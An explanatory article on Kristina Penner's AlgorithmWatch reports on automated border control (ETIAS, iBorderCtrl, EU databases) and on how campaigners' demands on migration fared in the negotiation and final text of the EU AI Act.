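# Kristina Penner, AlgorithmWatch and the EU AI Act's rules on migration

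## What did Kristina Penner write about automated border control?

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission proposed it in 2021, and it has been in force since August 2024. It covers, among other things, software that border, asylum and police authorities use on migrants and travellers, such as programs that score how risky a visitor is or compare a face with a passport photograph. Before the Act was proposed, Kristina Penner wrote about several of these systems in two reports, dated January 2019 and October 2020, for AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy organisation in Berlin. AlgorithmWatch and its allies later campaigned for a law that would ban some uses of AI on migrants and regulate others more tightly.

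Private foundations and individual donors fund AlgorithmWatch, which examines software that predicts or prescribes human behaviour or makes decisions automatically. Penner was its executive advisor in 2019. According to the staff biographies in AlgorithmWatch's *About Us* (2019), her research interests were automated welfare systems and social scoring, and her analysis of EU borders built on earlier research and counselling about how authorities apply European and German asylum law. She holds a master's degree in international studies and peace and conflict research from Goethe University Frankfurt. She later became operations manager. AlgorithmWatch's *More Algorithms, more Watchers*, an undated staff notice written while the Act was still a proposal, lists her duties in that job as organisational, team and personnel development and internal processes, and does not mention policy work.

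Penner's first text on borders is the EU chapter of *Automating Society* (2019), a survey of twelve member states and the EU institutions that AlgorithmWatch produced with the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation. Penner is the chapter's only named author. In the introduction, Brigitte Alfter, Ralph Müller-Eiselt and Matthias Spielkamp explain that the survey uses the term automated decision-making (ADM) because they find "AI" too fuzzy. They define an ADM system as including the model for reaching decisions, the algorithm that turns the model into code, the data, and the political and economic setting, including the choice to automate in the first place. They add that simple rule-based scoring, which few people would call AI, can still have a major impact on someone's life. At borders, a questionnaire with fixed rules may determine who boards a plane, so a law about AI may not cover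 everything Penner was writing about.

Each contributor had about five days for research, which was not enough time for investigations or freedom-of-information requests. Penner's chapter therefore relies on official documents, project websites, academic papers and press reports.

### The gap in Article 22

The EU already had a rule on automated decisions when Penner wrote. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them to a similar degree. The article's second paragraph allows exceptions.

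Penner explains that Article 22 applies only when a decision is fully automated, uses personal data and has serious consequences. The first condition excludes the most cases. Suppose a program gives a traveller a high risk score and an officer with a long queue turns the traveller away. On a strict reading, the officer made the decision, so Article 22 does not apply, even if the officer never questioned the score. Penner points out that people do follow such recommendations, knowingly or not. She concludes that the GDPR's provisions on ADM will very probably "only apply in the rarest of cases", while systems that prepare human decisions may stay in use.

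She also objects that the rule gives rights to individuals, whereas an ADM system can disadvantage a whole group without any one member being able to show that they were wronged. The transparency duties don't let outsiders examine a system closely enough to detect this. Experts also disagreed about what counts as a "decision" and whether the GDPR contains a right to an explanation.

Penner also reports points on the other side. The campaign group Privacy International noted that the GDPR was the first EU data protection law to define profiling explicitly. Guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities, finalised in February 2018, gave examples of a serious effect, including the loss of social benefits and exclusion from education or credit. Those examples help with the third condition but do little for the traveller in the queue, whose difficulty is with the first.

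Penner finds the word "solely" again in a separate directive that governs data processing by police and criminal justice authorities. Article 11 of the directive prohibits decisions "based solely on automated processing" that harm a person, unless a law authorises them and provides safeguards, including at least a right to human intervention. The directive goes further than the GDPR by prohibiting profiling that leads to discrimination based on sensitive data. Penner considered it an open question whether the directive binds private companies that work for the police.

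AlgorithmWatch extends the argument in the policy recommendations at the front of the 2019 report, which are not credited to an individual author. It warns that data protection law alone cannot deal with predictive policing, because software that sends patrols to a neighbourhood may not need any personal data.

### The databases and ETIAS

Both systems that the border part of the 2019 chapter describes in detail refer difficult cases to a human officer, an arrangement that Article 22 largely does not restrict. That part of the chapter does not mention Article 22 again.

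Penner starts with the EU's shared databases, which the EU agency eu-LISA runs. Three were already in operation: the Visa Information System (VIS); the Schengen Information System (SIS II), which circulates alerts about people and objects; and Eurodac, which holds asylum seekers' fingerprints. Three more were still to come: ECRIS-TCN, which would hold the criminal records of non-EU nationals; the Entry/Exit System (EES), which would log their border crossings; and the European Travel Information and Authorisation System (ETIAS). The EU also planned to make all six interoperable, so that an officer could search across them. Penner describes this as a gradual move from a "country-centric" to a "person-centric" approach to border control.

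ETIAS is for travellers who do not need a visa. The EU adopted its legal basis, Regulation (EU) 2018/1240, on 12 September 2018 (Adensamer, 2024). The traveller fills in a questionnaire about background and eligibility before the trip. The system then automatically compares the application with EU and Interpol databases, its own watchlist, and risk indicators, which are combinations of traits that officials have linked to irregular migration or security risks. (Penner's chapter uses the looser term "individual risk assessment".) If a database returns a hit, or the traveller has answered yes to one of the questions, officials check the data by hand and assess the risk within four weeks. They can refuse the application, and the traveller can appeal.

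ETIAS may approve an application on its own, but a refusal has to go through an official. A lawyer who wanted to invoke Article 22 would therefore have only automated approvals to challenge, and nobody has a reason to contest those.

The critics Penner cites worried about the influence of the database hit itself. Michael O'Flaherty, then director of the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency, asked whether merely knowing that a person has an entry in some database would affect later decisions about that person. He objected to discriminatory profiling, not to risk profiling as such, and thought discriminatory profiling more likely once authorities could see data on ethnicity, health, religion and sexual orientation side by side. The European Data Protection Supervisor, the watchdog over the EU's own institutions, called interoperability more a political choice than a technical one. Marie-Christine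 Vergiat, a member of the European Parliament, saw in it a "presumption of irregularity" that replaces the presumption of innocence.

Penner returned to ETIAS in the EU chapter of AlgorithmWatch's *Automating Society Report 2020*. She wrote the chapter with Fabio Chiusi, the report's project manager. They quote Ann-Charlotte Nygård, also of the Fundamental Rights Agency, on two more specific dangers. The system might unintentionally disadvantage applicants from an ethnic group with a high rate of irregular migration. It might also take into account convictions that Europeans would consider unreasonable, for example under laws against homosexuality. Nygård wanted experts from several disciplines to audit the algorithms.

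These are all predictions about a system that was not yet running. The 2019 report gave 2021 as the expected start for ETIAS and 2020 for the EES; the 2020 report gave 2022 for both. Penner and Chiusi cite an estimate that the connected databases would hold fingerprints, facial images and other data on up to 300 million non-EU nationals. They also point out that the EES regulation brought face recognition into EU law for the first time as a means of verifying identity.

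### iBorderCtrl

iBorderCtrl was a research project with money from Horizon 2020, the EU's research programme at the time. Security agencies from Hungary, Greece and Latvia took part, and the project ran its trials in those countries. Penner gives it more space in 2019 than any other border system, mostly because of one component, a lie detector.

The procedure had two stages. At home, the traveller registered online and uploaded pictures of a passport, a visa and proof of funds. A computer-animated border guard, adapted to the traveller's gender, ethnicity and language, then asked questions through the webcam while software analysed tiny facial movements and calculated the probability that the traveller was lying. The project called this "deception detection". At the border, officials compared the images from the interview with the passport and with photographs from earlier crossings, and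 the system recalculated the traveller's risk score. People who had passed the interview could cross without further investigation. The system took fingerprints and palm-vein images from those under suspicion, and a human officer reviewed their cases.

The lie detector's result was one part of a larger score. Other modules matched faces, checked documents for signs of forgery, and searched police databases and social media for information on the traveller. A risk assessment tool weighted the results and combined them into a single number for the border guard. The designers also envisaged a rewards scheme for frequent travellers whose crossings had caused no trouble.

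Penner criticises both the science of lie detection and the test behind the claims about the system's accuracy. She calls the science a fundamental question but does not pursue it. The test involved 32 people. Twenty-two were men, most were white Europeans, and only ten had an Asian or Arab background. After 13 questions, the system had judged single answers correctly 75 per cent of the time on average, which leaves a possible error rate of 25 per cent. Ten people are far too few to find out whether that rate is higher for some groups than for others.

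It is unclear how the figure carries over from a single answer to a whole interview. Suppose, for illustration, that the system misjudges one traveller in four and that 10 travellers out of 1,000 are lying. It would catch seven or eight of the liars and wrongly suspect about 248 honest people, so about 97 of every 100 suspected travellers would have told the truth.

Penner reports that the makers responded that no such technology could be 100 per cent accurate. They said the lie detector was one of many components, with a human in the loop, so it was "highly unlikely" that the whole system would amount to pseudoscientific border control. Their argument is partly convincing, because a weighted score can dilute the effect of a bad component. Its strength depends on how much weight the lie detector has, and on how an officer treats a traveller whom the machine has already marked as a probable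 liar.

The lie detector also faced a legal obstacle. The project's trials relied on participants' informed consent, but a real border check cannot, since a traveller who wants to enter has little choice. The project acknowledged on its website that EU law offered no other basis for the lie detector. In 2020, Penner and Chiusi described a similar case in Sweden, where the data protection authority found that a school could not rely on consent for a face recognition trial in one class because of the imbalance of power between the school and those giving consent.

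Penner ends the 2019 chapter by contrasting two statements about economic interests in iBorderCtrl. The scientists involved said that EU funding kept such interests out of the project. The Commission, in its own "success story" about iBorderCtrl, promised the partners a share in a European security market worth €128 billion by 2020.

The project ended in August 2019. In AlgorithmWatch's 2020 report, Penner and Chiusi call its results contradictory. The consortium had shown that the technology worked in principle, yet described the system on its website as a prototype that was not "currently suitable for deployment at the border". It also suggested there building on ETIAS and extending checks to wherever travellers are, such as on a bus or a train, without saying which modules it meant. Nobody had publicly evaluated the ADM tools, and a dispute over access to the project's documents reached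 the EU courts. Chiusi, who wrote the report's introduction alone, adds there that activists from the Greek group Homo Digitalis showed that no real traveller had taken part in the Greek trial. This is a serious weakness in a test of lie detection at a border, because volunteers who pretend to lie risk nothing.

### What the 2020 chapter adds

The second chapter discusses iBorderCtrl and ETIAS in a wider section on border management and surveillance. Its central claim is that technologies that can produce discriminatory results might end up being used on people, such as migrants, "who already suffer the most from discrimination". Penner and Chiusi describe this as a risk and give no error rates for migrants at any European border.

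The evidence in the chapter supports a claim of about that strength. The European Data Protection Supervisor, quoted at length in the chapter, says that face recognition has never been fully accurate and that people it wrongly identifies suffer the consequences. In the chapter's most detailed legal case, the Court of Appeal of England and Wales ruled in August 2020, on three of five grounds, that South Wales Police had used live face recognition unlawfully. The judges did not find that the software discriminated by race or sex, but they found that the police had never tried to establish whether it did. The iBorderCtrl tests, which included only ten people of Asian or Arab background, could be said to leave much the same question open.

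Penner and Chiusi also counted 38 EU-funded research projects then running under the border-security heading of Horizon 2020, within a security programme of almost €1.7 billion. TRESSPASS, which received nearly €8 million, aimed to build on iBorderCtrl's results and replace "rule-based" border checks with "risk-based" ones that assess a traveller's identity, possessions, capability and intent. FOLDOUT, with €8.2 million, combined sensors to detect people through dense foliage and ran pilots in Bulgaria. MIRROR, with just over €5 million, analysed social media and other sources to learn how people abroad see Europe, and to counter misconceptions that the project treated as a security threat. The list shows that iBorderCtrl was one of many EU-funded border projects, but not how many of these tools border guards ever adopted.

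The report's policy recommendations come before the chapter and do not carry Penner's or Chiusi's name. In them, AlgorithmWatch demands that the EU ban, until further notice, public uses of face recognition "that might amount to mass surveillance". It also asks for public registers of the ADM systems that authorities use, legally binding data access for researchers, and ways to audit algorithms. None of the recommendations is specifically about migrants. It would be wrong to quote the ban as Penner's personal demand, although the chapter does criticise the Commission for failing to act on face recognition.

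### From the White Paper to the AI Act

That criticism concerns the White Paper in which the Commission set out its early thinking behind the AI Act. Published in February 2020, it proposed strict requirements for "high-risk" AI and voluntary quality labels for the rest. Penner and Chiusi report the objection, which AlgorithmWatch shared, that the definition of risk was circular and too vague, so systems with serious consequences could escape the strict requirements. A leaked draft had contained a three-to-five-year moratorium on live face recognition in public places, but the final version called for a broad debate instead.

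The White Paper also distinguished remote identification, such as picking protesters out of a crowd, from authentication, such as unlocking a phone with one's face, and treated only remote identification as a problem. Checking a traveller against a stored image at a border gate looks much more like authentication.

The AI Act kept the idea of sorting by risk. *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act* (Kaminski and Selbst, 2026) describes it as a law modelled on European product safety rules, which assigns AI systems to risk tiers. Article 5 bans the practices in the top tier; AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Act* gives the example of systems that purposefully manipulate people to their detriment. Authorities and companies may use systems in the next tier, called high-risk, subject to duties such as risk management, human oversight and registration. Annex III lists the high-risk uses, including some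 in migration, asylum and border control. Certain other systems carry only a duty to inform people, and the Act places almost no new duties on most remaining AI. A border authority's obligations therefore depend heavily on a system's tier. The Act later classed lie detectors as high-risk rather than banning them.

Three institutions decide such questions. The Commission proposes the law. The European Parliament, whose members are directly elected, and the Council, made up of national ministers, each work out their own amendments. Negotiators from all three then settle a common text in closed talks called a trilogue, and Parliament and the Council vote on the result. Penner and Chiusi followed one of these negotiations in 2020, over a law on terrorist content online, and reported from a leaked document that only minor changes were still possible by then. It therefore helps campaigners to get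 what they want into Parliament's position early.

Searches in English and German found no interview, talk or article in which Penner comments on the AI Act. The public record of her views on automated border control consists of the two chapters, the second co-written. She and Spielkamp also presented the first report's main findings at the re:publica conference in Berlin on 7 May 2019. According to AlgorithmWatch's *#rp19-Vortrag*, the talk's title was about "citizen scoring" in the EU.

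Other people have spoken for AlgorithmWatch on the Act. Nikolett Aszódi, a policy and advocacy manager, covers the Act among other subjects, according to AlgorithmWatch's staff page *Nikolett Aszódi*. Sombetzki (2026) gave the German parliament an expert opinion, *Schriftliche Stellungnahme*, on the national law that implements the Act. Chiusi continued to work on borders, and was leading AlgorithmWatch's project "Automation on the Move" when Lea interviewed him for the German news site netzpolitik.org in 2024.

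## What did AlgorithmWatch and its allies ask lawmakers to change?

When the Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021, it listed four uses of AI in migration as high-risk in Annex III: lie detectors and software that infers emotions; software that assesses whether a person poses a security, health or irregular-migration risk; software that checks whether travel documents are genuine; and software that helps officials examine applications for asylum, visas and residence permits. The Act itself would permit all four. AlgorithmWatch and its allies wanted lawmakers to ban some of this software outright and lengthen the high-risk list, and they objected to an exemption for the EU's large databases.

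In its undated slides *Rules on migration, asylum and border management in the AI proposal*, DG HOME, the Commission's home affairs department, explained how it read the list. It placed the Visa Information System, ETIAS and airline passenger data screening under individual risk assessment. It called the lie detector a "hypothetical case", since no authority used one in practice, and cited iBorderCtrl as the research example.

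The department also drew up a table of migration tools that it considered low-risk. It included chatbots and software that forecasts the number of border crossings so that managers can assign staff, rates countries and travel routes, or searches past cases for risk indicators. The officials reasoned that an error in one of these tools mainly harms the authority, because staff are sent to the wrong place or officers pick out the wrong cases. A traveller might disagree, because if the software identifies young men of one nationality as a risk, officers may check all of them, although it never assessed any of them individually.

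The database exemption, in Article 83 of the proposal, covered AI components of the large-scale EU IT systems that were in service within three years of the Act's entry into force, unless a later change to a system's legal basis significantly altered the component's design or purpose. ETIAS was then due to start in 2022, so on that timetable its first version would have been exempt.

### The December 2022 letter

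By May 2022 campaigners had drafted amendments. *Uses of AI in migration and border control* (2022), from the international digital rights group Access Now, includes amendments to ban AI-based profiling of individuals, lie detectors and some predictive software. A month later Petra Molnar, of the Refugee Law Lab at York University, described the campaign's programme in nearly its final form in *The EU's AI Act and its Human Rights Impacts* (2022). Molnar supported the campaign but gave the Commission some credit for opening a discussion, through the high-risk label, about how to regulate border technology. Molnar objected that the proposal offered no way to ban any of it.

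The campaigners published the programme as an open letter on 6 December 2022, the date given in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *163 civil society organisation call on EU* (2022). Access Now, European Digital Rights (EDRi), the Platform for International Cooperation on Undocumented Migrants (PICUM) and the Refugee Law Lab wrote it, according to the copy in Amnesty International's *The EU AI Act must protect people on the move*. The list of signatories has 163 entries for organisations, including AlgorithmWatch, and 29 for individuals, who do not include Penner. AlgorithmWatch argued in its own introduction to the letter, *Joint statement*, that a mathematical formula cannot solve complex societal problems and that an algorithm may be biased against certain groups.

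The signatories made four demands on behalf of "people on the move", their term for migrants, asylum seekers and refugees. The full text is in Privacy International's *Joint statement*. They first asked lawmakers to add these systems to the prohibited practices:

- Forecasting software, when authorities use it to stop migration. It predicts where irregular crossings are likely, and authorities, often in non-EU countries that act as Europe's gatekeepers, can then block people's way. The signatories feared that this would prevent people from seeking asylum and expose them to refoulement, the forced return of a person to a place where they face persecution or serious harm.
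- Automated risk assessment and profiling, which judges whether a person might break the law or threaten security. The signatories called it inherently discriminatory, because it prejudges people on factors outside their control or on inferences from their personal characteristics.
- Emotion recognition and biometric categorisation, including lie detectors and software that picks out "suspicious" people by their appearance. The signatories considered lie detectors pseudo-scientific and feared that such tools would automate racial suspicion.
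- Remote biometric identification, such as face recognition at a distance, at borders and in and around detention facilities. Here the fear was that authorities would scan border areas to deter people from coming to claim asylum.

Second, the signatories asked lawmakers to add three entries to the high-risk list. One covered mobile fingerprint scanners and other biometric identification systems, which police use in identity checks that, according to the signatories, encourage racial profiling. Another covered surveillance drones and thermal cameras, which can help guards carry out illegal pushbacks, forcing people back over a border without examining their claims. The third covered forecasting for purposes other than stopping people, such as planning reception places, because a wrong forecast may leave a country unprepared and make it harder for people to get protection.

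The third demand was to apply the same rules to the large-scale EU IT systems as to every other high-risk system. The signatories pointed out that the EU planned to profile every applicant for a visa or travel authorisation. An exemption would create a double standard by giving people weaker safeguards because of their migration status.

The fourth demand was for transparency and oversight. Authorities would have to assess the effect of a high-risk system on fundamental rights before using it, publish the assessment, and register the system in an EU database. Affected people, and public interest organisations acting for them, could demand explanations, complain and obtain remedies. The signatories said these measures were needed because of the imbalance of power between border authorities and migrants.

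### Why not safeguards?

Many of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are meant to reduce mistakes. Suppliers have to use suitable data and test for accuracy, and a human must be able to override the result. The signatories wrote that some systems pose a risk that "will never be fixed by technical means or procedural safeguards". They gave no general argument for this, but their reasons for the individual bans suggest one.

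If the forecast is meant to help intercept people before they can claim asylum, better data and more testing increase the harm, because a more accurate forecast leads to more interceptions. Face recognition around a detention centre is similar, because it deters people whether or not it identifies them correctly. Lie detectors raise a different objection. If facial movements do not reveal lies, no calibration can make the detectors work. Even a risk profile that is right about a group on average may be an unfair reason to suspect an individual member.

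The argument about forecasts is persuasive to anyone who thinks the interceptions are wrong, but not to a government that regards them as legitimate border control. Their disagreement is more about migration policy than software. A ban would also be hard to enforce, because officials could use the same forecast to prepare beds or to send patrols.

The claim that all risk assessment is inherently discriminatory seems too broad. A score that depends on nationality can reasonably be called discriminatory, but that is much harder to say of a check for an earlier overstay, and the letter contains no error rates or case studies that would settle the question. Molnar had described a narrower ban, on profiling that uses personal and sensitive data, and AlgorithmWatch and its allies used similar wording in 2023.

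### The governments' case

The member states adopted their joint position in the Council on the day the letter appeared. Their ambassadors had unanimously agreed on 18 November to put the text forward. In the press release *Council of EU: General Approach on AI Act* (2022), the Czech minister Ivan Bartoš called the position a "delicate balance" between the uptake of AI and respect for citizens' rights.

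The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022) kept three of the four high-risk uses in migration and dropped the fourth, the checking of travel documents. The governments accepted none of the campaign's migration bans or additions to the migration list. CDT Europe, a digital rights organisation, judged that the governments had significantly restricted the Commission's proposal, particularly through exemptions for police and migration authorities.

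Lawmakers acknowledged in the preamble that people in migration procedures are often vulnerable and depend on the authorities' decisions, and concluded that accuracy, non-discrimination and transparency are particularly important there. They added that classifying a system as high-risk does not make it lawful. An authority that wanted to use a lie detector would still have to comply with the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights and with data protection law. That answers part of the campaigners' worry, since iBorderCtrl had found no legal basis for its lie detector except consent. But whether a lie detector is lawful still depends on other laws, which lawmakers can change.

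Operational secrecy was one argument for the exemptions. DG HOME wanted to limit disclosure about the AI that police and border authorities use, to protect public security and the secrecy of investigations. The Council likewise cited the confidentiality of sensitive operational data. Its text would require public authorities to register their high-risk systems, but would exempt police, border, immigration and asylum authorities. It would also exempt suppliers from registering migration systems. The concern is reasonable, because a smuggler who knows which routes a forecasting tool covers can choose another one.

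The signatories replied that people cannot challenge a system without understanding it, and that lawmakers should allow no transparency exemptions for police or migration authorities. The Council's own list of what a database entry contains supports their case. An entry includes the supplier, the product's name and purpose, the countries where it is available, and the instructions for use. The instructions might reveal a weakness, but the other items would not reveal a patrol route or a suspect's name. The need for secrecy therefore better justifies withholding some of the information than exempting whole authorities. But AlgorithmWatch and its allies later asked for public transparency about "what, when and how" authorities deploy such systems, and disclosing when could expose an operation.

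The governments also relied on the EU treaties, which leave national security to the member states alone. The Council added that national security work has its own operational needs and national rules. It therefore excluded AI used for national security from the Act, regardless of who uses it. If police later used the same system for ordinary law enforcement, the Act would apply.

AlgorithmWatch objected that the whole Act, including its limits on remote biometric identification, would cease to apply wherever a state alludes to its national security. The criticism appears in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Council's general approach on the AI Act provides for wide-ranging exemptions*. The treaty supports the governments' position that they are responsible for national security. It is less clear on whether border surveillance counts as national security or as ordinary border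 control. If a government can make that classification itself, it can decide whether the Act applies.

DG HOME also pointed to the usefulness of AI to border authorities, giving as examples automated border checks, monitoring of the sea, unmanned surveillance, predictive analytics and the analysis of geographical data. The department wanted to spare authorities paperwork that might hamper innovation and in-house development, and to keep the large-scale IT systems on schedule. Under the Council's dates, a component of those systems could enter service up to four years after the Act's entry into force and still be exempt, a year longer than the Commission had proposed.

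It also relaxed a rule requiring two people to separately confirm a biometric match before anyone acts on it. Border and asylum authorities could skip this step where it was disproportionate under EU or national law. Having a second officer check every match takes significant staff time at a busy crossing.

The officials gave no figures on how well any of these tools work, so their slides show only that authorities want them. The campaigners' complaint about a double standard is strongest on the databases. Fear of delay would justify a temporary exemption, but the databases' exemption had no end date and would last until a change in the law significantly altered the system. The Council asked only that the regular evaluations of each system take the Act's requirements into account.

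The Council also narrowed the definition of AI, a matter the open letter did not raise, to exclude software that only executes rules written by people. DG HOME had understood the proposal to cover rule-based systems and even "pure automation" of tasks. Under the narrower definition, the ETIAS questionnaire, or a comparison with risk indicators that officials had chosen by hand, might fall outside the Act regardless of what Annex III listed.

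AlgorithmWatch attributed part of the pressure for exemptions to Germany's interior ministry, then under Nancy Faeser. It reported that anonymous sources in government and parliament had confirmed that the ministry was behind the demands for weaker limits on biometric identification and more exemptions in policing and migration. According to heise online's *AI Regulation*, the German government was among those calling for a general ban on biometric mass surveillance, and in early November more than 20 organisations, including AlgorithmWatch, had urged it to keep its promise on the subject. If both accounts are right, the ministry was working against its own government's position.

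### Parliament's position

After the Council settled its position, the campaigners concentrated on Parliament. On 9 February 2023, while Parliament's committees were discussing which systems to ban, Access Now, EDRi, PICUM and the Refugee Law Lab launched the website of the #ProtectNotSurveil coalition. Access Now's *EU Negotiations On AI Systems Must #ProtectNotSurveil People On The Move* repeats the letter's calls for bans. *How the AI Act fails people on the move*, the coalition's statement on the final text, lists AlgorithmWatch as a member, along with Amnesty International and the Equinox Initiative for Racial Justice. AlgorithmWatch was not one of the four leading organisations.

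The coalition wanted bans specific to migration because lawmakers could prohibit predictive policing without banning similar profiling of migrants. Hope Barker of the Border Violence Monitoring Network (BVMN) made this argument in a press release from PICUM and BVMN, asking for a separate ban on algorithmic profiling in migration. The Council's restrictions on face recognition left a similar gap, because they applied to "publicly accessible spaces" and its preamble excluded border control areas from that term.

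According to Access Now's *Historic vote in the European Parliament* (2023), Parliament voted on 14 June 2023 to ban emotion recognition in border management, live remote biometric identification in public spaces, and predictive policing. It also met most of the campaign's demands on the high-risk list, the databases and transparency. But it did not ban automated risk assessment in migration procedures or forecasting used to curtail migration. Caterina Rodelli, Access Now's EU policy analyst, said that Parliament had drawn "a thick line between the haves and the have nots".

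| Demand | Commission, April 2021 | Council, December 2022 | Parliament, June 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban lie detectors at borders | High-risk | High-risk | Banned |
| Ban individual risk assessment in migration | High-risk | High-risk | Not banned |
| Ban forecasting used to stop migration | Not on the list | Not on the list | High-risk, not banned |
| Add border surveillance to the high-risk list | Not on the list | Not on the list | High-risk |
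| Cover the large-scale EU IT systems | Exempt if in service within three years | Exempt if in service within four years | Covered after a grace period |
| Make migration authorities register their systems | No duty on users | Exempt | Duty on public authorities |

Access Now still thought the grace period for the databases was much too long. It also criticised a change to Article 6 that would let developers decide for themselves that a system in a listed area was not high-risk.

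### The final talks

AlgorithmWatch took a larger part in the next appeal, as one of 13 organisations that drafted a statement for the trilogue. AlgorithmWatch and 149 others published the statement as *Final EU negotiations*. They again asked for the two migration bans that Parliament had left out. In response to the Council, they urged negotiators to reject the "blanket exemption" for national security, remove the Council's exceptions for police and migration control, and allow no exemption from registration. ENAR's *Council risks failing human rights in the AI Act*, a civil society statement of 28 November 2023, similarly warns against "arbitrary exemptions".

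During the last round of talks in December, 60 organisations, including AlgorithmWatch, and 26 experts signed another open letter, ARTICLE 19's *EU: AI Act negotiators must not trade away our rights* (2023). They accused governments of trying to keep lie detectors for policing and migration and to exempt both fields from transparency rules. By then, they were mainly defending what Parliament had already adopted. The letter does not mention the missing bans on risk assessment and forecasting in migration, which had little chance because neither Parliament nor the Council had asked for them.

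In a press release during the talks, AlgorithmWatch accused member states of "exerting extreme pressure" on Parliament to legitimise systems that Parliament wanted to ban, and Angela Müller, its head of policy and advocacy, called it unacceptable to accept such a deal behind people's backs. The talks were closed, so outsiders could not easily check how hard the governments were pushing. European Civic Forum's *After the trilogues, the EU AI Act falls short of needed guarantees* (2023) does confirm that most of the discussion before the compromise concerned exceptions in areas such as migration, law enforcement and national security.

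The negotiators reached a deal on 8 December 2023. Müller welcomed "big wins" but told AlgorithmWatch's readers that in security, policing and migration, authorities "can often avoid the reach of the Act's core provisions".

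## How far does the final law meet their demands on migration?

The European Parliament adopted the AI Act on 13 March 2024. The final text left out both bans that campaigners had sought specifically for migration, one on automated risk assessment and one on forecasting used to stop people. The #ProtectNotSurveil coalition's *A dangerous precedent*, a response to the vote, carries the names of 15 organisations, including AlgorithmWatch, and three individual researchers. They wrote that lawmakers had created a parallel legal framework for police, migration and national security authorities and exempted them from the Act's most important safeguards.

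A longer assessment, *EU's AI Act fails to set gold standard for human rights* (2024), followed on 3 April and compares the law with the demands of a wider civil society coalition. Aszódi presented it on AlgorithmWatch's website, but it is a joint analysis by eleven people from nine organisations, not including Penner. The contributors list several gains but judge the rules on migration weak and at times absent. They worked from a version dated 6 March 2024, and lawmakers have since amended the Act, so their criticisms need checking against the current text.

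### What Article 5 bans

The scorecard's broadest criticism is that none of the bans "meaningfully apply to the migration context". That is nearly right for the practices the campaigners cared about most.

Smuha's *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council* explains that Article 5 bans emotion recognition only in workplaces and educational institutions. The ban does not stop a border guard from using software to read a traveller's emotions. Parliament's negotiators gave up its wider ban in the trilogue.

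The ban on crime prediction covers software that relies solely on profiling or personality traits to predict whether a person will commit an offence. Penner criticised the word "solely" in the GDPR, and it has a similar effect here, because a prediction that also draws on facts about the person's conduct can fall outside the ban. The ban may also not cover predictions that someone will overstay a visa, since overstaying need not be a crime. The European Commission's *Migration, asylum and border control management*, a page of worked examples, describes software that ranks visa applicants by their predicted risk of overstaying, using nationality and similar proxies. The Commission treats this software as high-risk, and as banned only if it amounts to a general scoring of people's social behaviour.

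The ban on live remote biometric identification applies to police use in public places. It has exceptions for finding missing persons and victims of abduction or trafficking, for preventing an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and for locating suspects. Under the text reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5*, the suspected offence must be on a list annexed to the Act and carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. The preamble excludes border control areas from these public places, as the Council had wanted. The Commission therefore lists live face recognition at a border crossing as a high-risk use.

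Some bans do bind border authorities, which may not build a face recognition database by scraping pictures from the internet. The scorecard lists biometric categorisation as prohibited only at work and in education. This seems to be a mistake, because the ban on using biometric data to infer sensitive characteristics, such as race or religion, has no such limit, although it contains an exception for some police work.

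The coalition went further and wrote that the Act "even encourages" dangerous systems. The Act's text does not support that, because listing a use in Annex III does not authorise it. The annex's migration heading, which SpringLex reproduces, covers the listed uses only "in so far as their use is permitted under relevant Union or national law".

### What the campaign gained

The migration part of Annex III has four entries, three of which come from the Commission's proposal. The fourth is new and covers AI used to detect, recognise or identify people in migration and border control, except AI used to verify travel documents.

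This meets much of the demand to regulate border surveillance. The Commission's examples include watchtowers, drones and satellite services that flag people for a patrol, software that tracks people in reception or detention centres, and sensors that find people hidden in vehicles. The entry does not cover systems used only to rescue people at sea.

The coalition's complaint that the list leaves out "biometric identification systems" is therefore hard to understand. The scorecard narrows the complaint to identification that is not remote, such as fingerprint scanners. Even the narrower complaint looks doubtful, since the entry does not require identification to be remote. The entry seems to cover an AI-based scanner that establishes who a migrant is, though it may not cover one that police use in ordinary street checks. The complaint about forecasting tools is correct.

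According to Smuha, the supplier of a high-risk system must control its risks and errors, document how it works, keep automatic logs and make it secure. A public authority must carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before using it. The scorecard's contributors claim some of the credit for that assessment, and for the rule that public authorities must register their use of high-risk systems, in addition to the registration required of suppliers.

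They doubt that the assessment will prevent much harm. The authority has to list the risks to people and say what it will do if those risks materialise, but the Act does not explicitly require it to decide whether the risks are acceptable or to prevent them. Late in the negotiations, lawmakers removed a duty to involve affected people and civil society. Migration authorities do not have to publish even a summary. A supervisor who reads the assessment could object to it, but an authority can avoid sending it by citing exceptional reasons of public security.

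People can also complain to a supervisory authority and ask for an explanation of certain decisions that rely on a high-risk system. The scorecard objects that affected people have no right to representation and that public interest organisations cannot complain. The second objection seems wrong, because Smuha reads the Act as allowing any natural or legal person to complain, and an association is a legal person. An association could therefore complain in its own name, although the Act gives asylum seekers no right to have it act on their behalf.

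### The exemptions

The final law keeps the Council's exclusion of national security. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the current wording, which excludes systems "where and in so far" as they serve "exclusively" military, defence or national security purposes. The coalition feared that governments could apply this to any matter of migration. The word "exclusively" makes that harder, because a camera network that also serves ordinary border control stays within the Act for that use. Annex III also supports a narrower reading, because its migration entries would cover almost nothing if all border control were national security. But the Act does not define national security and, as the scorecard notes, it is unclear who in each country would check a government's claim. The contributors add that the exclusion conflicts with the case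 law of the EU's Court of Justice, which in their view requires a case-by-case assessment.

Article 6(3) lets a supplier decide that its own system is not high-risk even if the system's use is on the list. The scorecard attributes this to heavy industry lobbying. A supplier can use the exception only if the system performs a narrow procedural task, improves work a human has already completed, looks for patterns in past decisions or does preparatory work. The exception is never available for a system that profiles people, so risk scores and credibility ratings remain high-risk, and it mostly applies to software that sorts files or transcribes interviews.

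One of the Commission's examples suggests that the campaigners still had reason to worry. Software that extracts location data from a person's phone to show their travel route could count as preparatory, as long as it presents all the data neutrally. It is high-risk if it uses the same data to check the person's story, although the search is about as intrusive for the phone's owner in both cases.

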